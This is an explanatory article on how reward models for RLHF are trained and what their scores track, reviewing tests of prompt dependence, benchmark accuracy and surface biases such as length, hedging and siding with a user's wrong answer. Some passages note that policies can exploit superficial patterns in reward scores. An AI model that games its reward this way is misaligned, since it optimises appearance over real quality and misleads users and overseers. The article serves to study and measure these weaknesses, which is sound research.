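# What reward models learn: answer quality, future value, raters' views or surface features

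## How a reward model is trained and what its score could mean

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, that stands in for human preference. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models towards goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as being helpful in conversation. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the wider method, known as RLHF, into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Third, they have the language model, now called the policy, write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that its scores rise. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method became standard around the launch of ChatGPT,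 used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

The policy will learn to produce more of whatever the score measures, but nobody chooses directly what that is. The training data record only which of two responses someone preferred, and a network can reproduce those choices in more than one way.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model by text and chose the more helpful of two responses at every turn. In the red-teaming tasks, where the aim was to draw out bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one. The meaning of a label therefore depends on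 the instructions the raters were given. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is, but Lambert reports that most teams reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team included the strength of the preference in the training loss, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains. The label is usually a single bit, which leaves out the rater's identity, their reasons and the strength of their preference.

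A reward model usually starts as a language model. A language model ends in a matrix that turns its last activation (the list of numbers that the final layer computes at the last token) into one value for every entry in the vocabulary. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models that come to prefer harmful responses, describes how developers replace this matrix with one that has a single output, called the reward head. The rest of the network stays in place, along with whatever it learned in earlier training.

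The usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and item A beats item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strength is e raised to the power of the score r, this becomes the logistic function of the score difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice.

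If two responses have scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 0.82 of being chosen, or odds of 4.5 to 1. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chose that response and 1.70 if the rater chose the other. In the second case, training will push the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5 but leaves the difference, the probability and the loss unchanged.

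Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss on any training example. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that this objective constrains only relative differences. The trained network still returns a definite number, but its general level on a given prompt is a by-product of the starting weights and how the network happens to generalize. If a recipe scores 6 and a piece of tax advice scores 2, the training gives no basis for calling the recipe the better answer. Applying a fixed cut-off across many prompts, such as keeping every response that scores above 4, has the same weakness.

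The difference between two responses' scores on the same prompt carries information about how often raters chose each one. If 100 raters compare the two responses and 82 pick A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1.5 above B's. That holds whether A is more accurate, A is merely longer, or the 82 raters share a taste that the other 18 do not. The loss is the same function in all these cases, so it cannot determine what the score means.

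### The two uses of the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses with high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from where the policy started. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory and credits Ziegler and colleagues, in 2019, with an early use of it on language models. The policy π should maximize

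(average score of π's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. With β at zero, there is no penalty, so training maximizes only the average score and the policy may lose abilities it had before.

This objective has an exact solution in theory. The best policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the two responses above, with a gap of 1.5, a β of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by 4.5, and a β of 0.1 multiplies them by e^15, about 3.3 million. With a weak penalty, a modest gap can therefore make the policy almost certain to favour the higher-scoring response, whatever caused the gap. The undetermined constant doesn't affect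 the result, because it multiplies every response to the prompt by the same factor and cancels in the rescaling. Some algorithms also remove it explicitly. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes training that subtracts the average reward of the responses sampled for a prompt from each response's reward.

Best-of-n is simpler and leaves the weights unchanged. The policy draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying every gap between them by ten would not change the result. Under the objective above, it would have the same effect as dividing β by ten. The constant again drops out because all n responses share a prompt.

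Scalar reward models are no longer the only source of reward in training. In mathematics and code, a program can often compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use generative reward models, which are language models that write a judgement before giving a score or a ranking, often against a rubric of explicit criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing scalar reward models with a generative one, with rule-based checks where answers are easy to verify. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a mixture of checks, judged rubrics and generative reward models that its team calibrated to human judgements. *GLM-5* uses trained models that score outcomes alongside rules and generative judges. It describes the trained models as efficient and low in noise but easier for a policy to exploit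 through superficial patterns, and the generative ones as harder to exploit but noisier. Findings on accuracy differ. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones, while Lambert finds that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks built to evaluate reward models. It is hard to say how much commercial systems rely on each kind of reward because developers often document these practices only in part, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) observes.

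### Five claims about the score

Standard descriptions tend to settle the meaning of the score by definition. Wu (2025) writes in *Sailing by the Stars* that a reward model evaluates the quality of an output. Lambert describes the score as the probability that a response is "of high quality", explaining in brackets that this means being the chosen answer of a pair. The training data shows only which response was chosen. It is a question of fact whether that response is also better, and whether the network learned what made it better. There are at least five possible answers to what the score means, and each could be false of a given reward model.

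The usual reading is that the score measures the quality of a response to its prompt. If so, the score should fall when someone adds an error to the response without changing its length or style. It should also depend on the prompt. If A and B are good responses to different prompts, each should outscore the other under its own prompt. If A wins under both, the score is not measuring how well a response answers its prompt. The test has to compare A with B under each prompt, because a change in A's score alone from one prompt to another could come entirely from the undetermined constant.

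A second candidate is expected future value. On this reading, the score tracks the total reward still to come if a particular policy continues from this point, which is what a value function estimates in reinforcement learning. The terms are easy to confuse. Wu, for example, calls the layer that produces an ordinary reward score a "value head". Lambert distinguishes reward models, which learn from fixed labels on whole responses, from value functions, which learn from what the current policy goes on to do. A value function's targets therefore change as the policy changes. For models that score single steps of an argument, Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish labels for a step's expected contribution to the final answer from labels for whether the step is correct. To test whether a score tracks future value, a researcher can stop a response or conversation partway, have a named policy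 continue it many times, and average the results. If the score at the stopping point predicts that average no better than a judgement of the text so far would, the claim has little support.

The score may instead reproduce the views of the particular people who gave the labels, in which case other raters would have produced a different reward model. To test this directly, researchers can have two groups label the same pairs, train a reward model on each set of labels from the same starting network, and check whether each model's scores match its own group's labels where the groups disagree. A test that takes less work compares one existing model's scores with the recorded opinions of several groups. Both tests need questions on which people disagree, because where everyone agrees, a score that tracked the raters' views and a score that tracked quality would favor the same answers.

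Surface features are properties such as length, formatting or a confident tone, which can change without changing how well the response answers. If the score depends on one of these features, it should change when someone rewrites a response to alter only that feature. If the score stays the same across a fair range of responses, that is evidence that it doesn't depend on the feature. Altering only one feature is difficult because, for example, a longer version of an answer usually contains something new, which may deserve a higher score.

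The last claim is that a reward model's scores partly reflect leanings its base model (the language model from which it started) had before any training on preference pairs. No set of pairs covers every topic, so these leanings may survive where the pairs have no bearing. If so, two reward models that start from different base models but train on identical pairs should disagree, and their disagreements should match leanings measured in the base models themselves. If the two models give the same scores, or their differences look random, the claim is wrong.

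More than one of these claims can be true of the same reward model. Quality, future value and surface features are things the score might track, while the raters and the base model are possible sources of its preferences. A reward model might favour long responses because the raters liked them or because the base model already favoured them, and in both cases the score tracks length. The score can also track several things at once. In an invented case, a gap of 1.5 between two responses could consist of 0.9 for better content, 0.4 for greater length and 0.2 for a turn of phrase that the base model favoured. Between two responses of equal length, length would contribute nothing. Whether a statement such as "the score is mostly quality" is true therefore always depends on which pairs are compared, and it can be true of the pairs in a benchmark but false of the responses that a policy writes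 later.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs does not decide the matter

The most common figure for a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose, on pairs it did not see in training. An invented test set of 100 pairs shows how little this can reveal. The better response is the longer one in 90 pairs and the shorter one in the other 10. Raters choose the better response in 80 of the 90 pairs and in 5 of the 10. A reward model whose score depends only on quality would agree with the raters on 85 of the 100 pairs, and so would one whose score depends only on length.

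| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Quality-only model agrees with raters | Length-only model agrees with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Better response is shorter | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| All pairs | 100 | 85 | 85 |

Both models score 85 per cent. They choose the same answer on the 90 pairs and disagree on the other 10, where each is right on five. If the raters had sided with quality in seven of those ten pairs, the scores would be 87 and 83 per cent, and a model that mixed quality and length could score anywhere in between. That difference rests on ten pairs and could easily be chance. A test set a hundred times as large would make the difference reliable but no bigger.

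Test pairs that break the training set's correlation between length and quality can distinguish the quality-only model from the length-only model. For example, on 100 pairs where the better response is always the shorter one and careful experts supply the labels, the quality-only model's accuracy would be near 100 per cent and the length-only model's near zero. Adding more pairs like those in the held-out set does not help much, because that set has the same correlation as the training set.

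Reward models may also learn surface features other than length. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, one language model wrote all the training responses, so a reward model could have learned to recognize that writer's style instead of judging the content. Held-out pairs from the same writer would not reveal this, because they would share the style. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* therefore tests on 799 separate pairs written by Claude Opus 4.8. This guards against cues specific to the first writer, but not against cues common to both.

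Accuracy also favours the claim that reward models learn raters' views, because it measures agreement with the raters. A model that had learned the raters' mistakes perfectly would score higher than one that had learned only quality. Liu and colleagues also warn that accuracy on pairs may not match results when the reward model is used for best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained policies against successive versions of one generative judge, and the version with the highest accuracy on fixed test data was not necessarily the best one to train against.

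### Three senses of "represents"

Someone who says that a reward model represents quality or length may mean that the score depends on that property. A researcher can test this without examining the inside of the network, by changing that property of the response, keeping the others as constant as possible, and checking whether the score changes.

The speaker may instead mean that the property can be read from the network's activations. To test this, a researcher records activations for many responses and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The causal sense also requires that some part of the activations both carries the property and helps produce the score. Researchers usually test this with activation patching, in which they replace that part with the corresponding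 part from another input and see whether the score changes.

A probe can sometimes read a property from a reward model's activations even though that property has no effect on the score. The reward head multiplies each number in the last activation, h, by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the score is w · h plus a constant. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 dimensions, but the score depends only on its position along one direction, that of w. Suppose a probe can tell Spanish responses from English ones by their position along another direction, at right angles to w. Moving h any distance along that direction would leave the score unchanged. Activations probably contain a good deal of such information, since the base model learned to predict text of every kind and had to represent much that has no bearing on preference. The same information in an earlier layer might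 still affect the score, because later layers can combine it with other information before the head computes the score.

Conversely, a score can respond to length even if no part of the network counts words. It might rise a little with each bullet point, worked example and polite closing line, all of which are more common in long responses. The behavioural test would show an effect of length, but a search for the component responsible would turn up several components with small effects, none of them specific to length.

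The behavioural sense is the relevant one for what a policy will learn to do, because the policy can change only its responses during training. Explaining an unwanted preference, or removing it without retraining the whole model, requires the causal sense.

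## Testing whether the score depends on how well the prompt is answered

If a reward model has learned answer quality, its score has to depend on the prompt as well as the response. A researcher can test this by keeping the response fixed and changing the prompt. The researcher can also keep the prompt fixed and damage the response.

### The changes and what a measure of quality should do

| Change | What a measure of answer quality should do |
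|---|---|
| Reword the prompt without changing the request | Scores stay about the same |
| Replace the prompt with an unrelated one | Every score falls, and gaps between responses shrink because all of them now fail |
| Change one detail of the prompt, such as a number or a word limit | Responses that fit the new detail overtake those that fit only the old one |
| Remove the prompt | No clear prediction |
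| Put an error into the response or cut off its ending | The score falls |

Removing the prompt is the easiest of these changes to make but the hardest to interpret. An answer has no definite quality without a question, and an empty prompt is probably unlike anything in the training data. A good answer also often reveals what was asked. From "The direct train from Leeds takes two hours and a quarter", a reader can infer most of the traveller's question. If the score stays about the same without the prompt, the model may be ignoring prompts, or it may be inferring the question from the response. Replacing the prompt with a wrong one is more informative because the wrong prompt conflicts with the answer.

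Each prompt adds an undetermined constant to the score, so when a single response scores lower with the wrong prompt, the fall may reflect the constants rather than the mismatch. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the gaps between responses, or by drawing the wrong prompts at random from the same set and averaging the results. Each prompt then serves about equally often as the right one and a wrong one, so the constants cancel in the average, though not for any single response.

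### Mathematical solutions without their questions

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known removal experiment. It tested four reward models for mathematics, two from the Skywork family and two built on Llama 3.1. These models learn from labels that mark each solution as correct or incorrect, not from preference pairs. Their scores estimate a probability and have no undetermined constant, so a change in a single score can be interpreted on its own. Because of this difference in training, the results may not carry over to reward models for chat.

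Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question, on problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level, and measured how much each score changed when they altered the input. Removing the question changed the scores least. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had the largest effect of the three, especially on school arithmetic. Changes to the solution had a larger effect than removing the question. Cutting the second half often changed scores more than cutting the first, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. The researchers conclude that the scores depend on whether a solution is coherent, and little on whether it solves the problem.

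Their best-of-n results make that conclusion harder to accept. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four test sets when the reward model picks one of several candidate solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the candidates for the Skywork row, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated those for the other two.

| Reward model and number of candidates | No selection | Normal input | Question removed | Second half of solution removed | Wrong question |
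|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama 8B scoring whole solutions, 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B scoring steps, 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

The Llama model that scores whole solutions kept 7.4 of its 10.4-point gain when the question was removed, but lost the entire gain when it was given the wrong question. The wrong question would not have reduced the gain if the score reflected only the solution's coherence. A score that measured correctness would be low for every candidate, so selection would be more or less random and should give about the same result as no selection. Both Llama models came close to that result. The Skywork model kept about half of its gain with the wrong question, but its full gain was only 2.1 points.

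A score that measures correctness would also change when the numbers in the question change, because a solution that starts from 12 apples is wrong if the question now has 17. The bare-answer condition is better evidence for the team's view. A correct final answer is still correct without its working, so removing the working should barely change a score that came from solving the problem. The scores changed a lot, which suggests that these models check the working and do not solve the problem independently, although a bare answer is also an unusual input for them.

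### Chat reward models under the wrong prompt

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model trained on preferences. They took pairs of responses from two of the model's training datasets and had it score each pair again under other prompts from the same dataset. The gap between the two responses' scores stayed centred on its original value, so the model still favoured the same response by about the same margin, even though neither response now answered the prompt.

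In standard training, a reward model can lower the loss on every pair by scoring the responses without using the prompt, because each prompt in a preference dataset usually comes with its own pair of responses. The model had also trained on these pairs, so it could have memorized which response won.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested a wider set of prompt substitutions on data with human ratings of helpfulness. They scored each response under its own prompt, three rewordings of it, four random prompts from the same set, the most similar other prompts, three related tasks, and a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." The table shows their results for six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer, a dataset with four rated responses per prompt. The second column gives the average fall in score under random wrong prompts, in standard deviations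 of the original scores. The other columns show how closely the score follows the human ratings among responses to the same prompt. A value of 0.39 means the score rises by 0.39 standard deviations when the rating rises by one.

| Reward model | Fall under wrong prompts | Link with ratings, own prompt | Link with ratings, fixed instruction | Link with ratings, wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
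| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.45 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.05 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.95 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 2.63 | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

All six models' scores depend heavily on the prompt. For five of the models, a response scored higher under its own prompt than under all four wrong ones at least 98 per cent of the time. For Tulu-3 the figure was 88 per cent, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Wrong prompts also weakened the link between scores and people's ratings for every model. For three models the link reversed, with less preferred responses scoring slightly higher, perhaps because vague answers clash less with a question they were not written for. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the link weakened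 for all six models but stayed positive. If the gaps between responses' scores had come from the responses alone, as Mao and colleagues' result suggests for their model, wrong prompts would not have weakened the link.

Scores fall more when the prompt is a worse match for the answer. On HelpSteer2, rewording the prompt moved scores by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. Replacing it with a related task lowered them by 1.1 to 2.6, and replacing it with a random prompt lowered them by 1.1 to 3.7. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried prompts that asked for less or more than the original task, and most of these lowered scores by around one standard deviation. A measure of quality should behave roughly like this, since an answer to a related question is still somewhat useful.

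#### How much of the variation belongs to the prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a single statistical model to the scores from original, borrowed and fixed prompts. The match between a response and its own prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response itself. When a response was paired with a wrong prompt, the choice of prompt affected the score about as much as the choice of response.

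They also report how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts, which is easy to confuse with the previous figure. On HelpSteer2, this share is between 34 and 64 per cent for the six models and about zero for the human ratings. Much of this between-prompt variation remains when one fixed instruction replaces every prompt, so a large share does not establish a large effect of the prompt. Responses to the same question resemble one another in topic and form, and a score can reflect that resemblance even when the model is not given the question. The undetermined constant can also move the share to almost any value without changing any preference.

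In practice the constant carries some information. On HelpSteer, the average score of a prompt's responses correlates with their average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, and under the fixed instruction the correlation drops to between −0.03 and 0.15. To test whether this matters for choosing training data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30 per cent of responses across all prompts, first by raw score and then after subtracting each prompt's average score on separate reference responses. Subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the kept set by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, with the largest drop for a model trained on preference pairs. A fixed cut-off across prompts therefore works better than one would expect from the loss alone.

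#### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Small differences in input formatting can change the result. Chat models mark the end of a response with a special token, and the reward head uses the activation at the last token. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the end marker, the penalty for a wrong prompt fell from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51 for Skywork-Reward-V2 and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. A researcher who omitted the marker by mistake would have concluded that these models hardly use the prompt.

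The other risk is that some prompts raise the score of any response. As a control, the researchers replaced each response with the same polite stock reply. The original prompt then beat random prompts only as often as chance predicts, so the large penalties above come from the mismatch. But it still beat related tasks 43 per cent of the time for DPA and 47 per cent for the older Skywork model, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Part of the penalty these two models give for related tasks therefore doesn't depend on the response.

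### When the prompt decides which response is best

A harder test than detecting an irrelevant answer is to take several reasonable responses and change the prompt so that each becomes the best one in turn. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 such cases. Language models wrote four responses to each task in different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

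A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would get 50 per cent of pairs right and choose the best of the four 25 per cent of the time. The best of 24 reward models reached 70 per cent on pairs and 49 per cent on choosing the best. Tulu-3, which had by far the smallest wrong-prompt penalty in *Poolwise*, reached 63 per cent on pairs. These scores respond to what the user asks for, but far from reliably. Some of the shortfall may be due to debatable labels, because the responses differ mainly in style and language models did most of the quality control. People inspected a fifth of the cases.

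### What accuracy on RewardBench 2 supports

Developers usually cite benchmark accuracy as evidence that a reward model measures quality. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, introduced a harder successor to the original RewardBench, built on new prompts from people, on which models score about 20 points lower. As *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it, the benchmark has 1,865 cases in six subsets, and outside the subset on ties each case has one chosen response and three rejected ones. Random choice would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the same six models on five of the subsets:

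| Subset | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on the question) | 51 | 97 | 96 |
| Safety | 53 | 94 | 94 |
| Factuality | 52 | 80 | 80 |
| Math | 45 | 76 | 76 |
| Precise instruction following | 30 | 49 | 49 |

The results on factuality and mathematics support the quality interpretation. The correctness of a mathematical answer does not depend on anyone's taste, and 76 per cent is three times the chance rate. The best-of-n gains in Xu and colleagues' study also support this interpretation. When the Llama model that scores whole solutions selected the answers, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 54.0 to 74.7 per cent.

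High accuracy can also come from differences that are visible without the prompt. On GSM8K the same model still reached 68.6 per cent with the question removed, so about 70 per cent of its gain came from the solution alone. Sound working and correct answers tend to go together. A refusal can also be recognized without seeing the request, which may raise accuracy on safety. Accuracy is lowest on precise instructions, where the right choice depends on a constraint that appears only in the prompt. The other subsets may contain easier cues, but checking a constraint such as a word count is also hard in itself.

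The clearest comparison comes from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which picks the right response in 96 per cent of the Focus cases but 70 per cent of Zhou and Li's pairs. A scorer that ignored the prompt would get 50 per cent of those pairs. On its own, the Focus figure would overstate how well the model's score follows what a user asked for. A simple control would be to run a benchmark twice, the second time with the prompts shuffled, and report the difference in accuracy. Any accuracy that remains after shuffling does not depend on how well the response answers its prompt.

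A more direct test of content is to introduce errors into the response. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes programming pairs in the original RewardBench that contain one correct implementation and one buggy one. The six models scored between 67 and 98 per cent on the benchmark's reasoning section. To isolate the effect of the error, the two responses in each pair must also match in style. The section on surface features discusses RM-Bench, a benchmark designed for that purpose.

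### Training the score to depend on the prompt

Two methods try to strengthen the dependence during training. Mao and colleagues split the gap between two responses into a part that comes from the responses alone and a part that comes from the prompt. The prompt-free part is the number g for which

average of 1 / (1 + e^−(gap − g)) = 1/2

where the average runs over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the two responses. If two prompts are equally likely, and the gap is 3 under one and 1 under the other, g is 2 and the prompt contributes +1 or −1. Their method trains first on pairs with a small g and postpones those in which the responses alone already settle the preference. They report better generalization than strong baselines.

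Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reason that a prompt should be recoverable from a response that addresses it. They train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. They use four responses to each prompt so that incidental features such as length tend to average out. The decoder's error, s, is small when the response is on topic. They add k(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) to the score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss. In theory the trained score equals the ordinary score minus k times s, so off-topic responses lose points.

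On a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came from reasoning (82.9 to 89.9) and the harder chat questions (63.4 to 68.9). The team also had a language model lengthen good responses in two ways, once staying on topic and once drifting slightly from it. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50 per cent of the time, and the new one 64 per cent. So an ordinary reward model can penalize a completely unrelated answer, as in *Poolwise*, but fail to penalize one that drifts slightly.

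But dependence on the prompt is only one part of quality. The decoder's error could not distinguish chosen from rejected responses (its accuracy was about 49 per cent), and Lu and colleagues warn that it may favour answers that are on topic but false. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.7 to 88.2 per cent. The best response to a harmful request departs from what the user literally asked, so a refusal looks off topic. The team switches the extra term off in extreme cases, which make up about 7 per cent of the training data.

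### Reward models that write before scoring

A generative reward model that works through the question in writing might depend on the prompt more than one that returns a number directly. *Libra* (2025) offers indirect support. On competition mathematics, most of the judges it tested were more accurate when told to answer the question themselves before comparing responses, a step that requires the question. The experiment measured accuracy but did not test the judges with substituted prompts.

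Giving a judge model explicit criteria does not fully override its default preferences. *Omni-Reward* (2025) first recorded which responses two older models chose without criteria, then gave them criteria. When the criteria called for the opposite choice, accuracy was 26 per cent lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 per cent lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when the criteria agreed with the default choice.

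The scoring method can matter as much as the model. In Zhou and Li's test, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 67 per cent of pairs right when used as a verifier, 58 per cent when it ranked the responses as a list, and 44 per cent when it rated each one separately. The test counts ties as errors, which penalizes coarse ratings. A fair test of written reasoning would therefore keep the model and scoring method fixed, and measure the wrong-prompt penalty with and without reasoning. The judges in *Poolwise*, which include Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave only a digit, and none of the other studies makes this comparison.

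## Testing for length, format and other surface features

A reward model can take full account of the prompt and still give extra points for length, bullet points or a confident tone. The tests for this differ mainly in how well they separate such features from the content.

### Why a correlation with length proves little

The easiest test is to score a large set of responses and correlate the scores with their lengths. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this kind. According to the summary in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the longer response was the chosen one in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset. Although this imbalance was mild, the scores of reward models trained on such pairs correlated strongly with length.

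A correlation between length and score doesn't show that length caused the higher scores. An answer about descaling a kettle that includes a reminder to rinse it afterwards is both longer and better than the same answer without the reminder, so a score that tracked only quality would also be higher for it. Length and score can also correlate across different prompts if those that call for long answers happen to have high undetermined constants, even if the model never gives the longer of two answers to the same question a higher score.

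A reward model's scores can rise with length across a benchmark even if the model penalizes extra length when the answer stays the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between length and score for five reward models on RewardBench 2 and found it positive for all five, between 0.27 and 0.61. It also tested how often correct answers to school arithmetic problems beat incorrect ones, before and after padding the correct answers. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose correlation was 0.30, padding lowered that rate from 84.9 to 71.0 per cent. On a separate set of chat prompts, with 64 responses to each, the correlation within prompts averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. The two correlations are not strictly comparable because the prompts were different, but part of the larger one probably comes from differences between prompts.

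### Rewriting the response twice

A better test changes only the length of a response. Language models can do the rewriting, but they also make changes that nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else it was asked to change. If typos lower the score, the rewritten version will score higher for a reason unrelated to length.

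Their method compares two rewritten texts with each other, and never an original with a rewrite. For length, it works as follows:

1. Label each response in a dataset as long or short.
2. Have a language model rewrite each long response as a short one and each short response as a long one, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result back, so that long responses become long again and short ones short.
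4. Score both rewrites under the original prompt and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.
5. Average these differences over the dataset.

In the invented example below, length adds 0.4 points and scattered typos subtract 0.8. The long response has typos but better content, and the short one has no typos.

| Response | Score of original | Score of first rewrite | Score of second rewrite |
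|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with typos | 3.0 (long) | 3.4 (short) | 3.8 (long) |
| Short, no typos | 1.6 (short) | 2.0 (long) | 1.6 (short) |

Comparing the two originals gives 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4, which mixes the effect of length with those of content and typos. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4 for the long response and 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4 for the short one. These average to zero because shortening the long response also removed its typos. Comparing each response's two rewrites gives the true effect both times, 3.8 − 3.4 = 0.4 and 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4. The prompt's constant also cancels.

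Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right estimate on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be the same in both directions, and their effect on the score must not depend on length. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A language model usually lengthens an answer by adding an example or a reason, and shortens one by dropping a caveat. The second rewrite does not cancel these changes in content because they go along with the change in length. The method then measures the effect of length together with whatever the rewriter tends to add. Judging how serious this is requires reading a sample of the rewrites.

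The researchers tested RATE on an effect that should be zero. They estimated how much beginning with a vowel changed a film review's score from the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, after adding typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 with its typos and −5.6 after each of the two rewrites. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would put the effect of the vowel at −2.0, while RATE compares the two rewrites and puts it at zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from the originals and from single rewrites moved further from zero, but RATE's stayed close to it.

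For several of the leading reward models of the time, the effect of length was much smaller when measured with double rewrites than when measured by simply comparing long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. The developer NCSOFT had built a reward model to correct several faults in FsfairX, including its preference for length. With double rewrites, the improvement on length looked smaller than it had at first, and the new model may have begun to penalize complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough to use routinely.

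### Five reward models under controlled changes

*One Bias After Another* gives the widest set of measurements on recent models. Three of its five reward models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and were trained the same way from different base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth is an older, weaker model from OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa.

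Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each effect with the same simple correction. They averaged the last activation, h, separately over responses with and without a feature, then scaled the difference between the averages to length one to get a direction p. They replaced h with h − (p · h)p before passing it to the reward head. Because the score is w · h plus a constant, where w is the head's weight vector, this subtracts (p · h)(w · p), the part of the score that came from the head's weight along p.

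The table shows the results for padding, hedging and agreement with the user. The first three columns of figures give how often a correct arithmetic answer outscored an incorrect one. The table also shows how much accuracy fell when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins (%) | Padded correct answer wins (%) | Padded, after correction (%) | Cost of hedging (points) | Cost of hedging, after correction | Sides with user's wrong answer (%) |
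|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 | −3.6 | 63 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6 | −1.5 | 43 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1 | 1.8 | 24 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6 | 0.5 | 58 |
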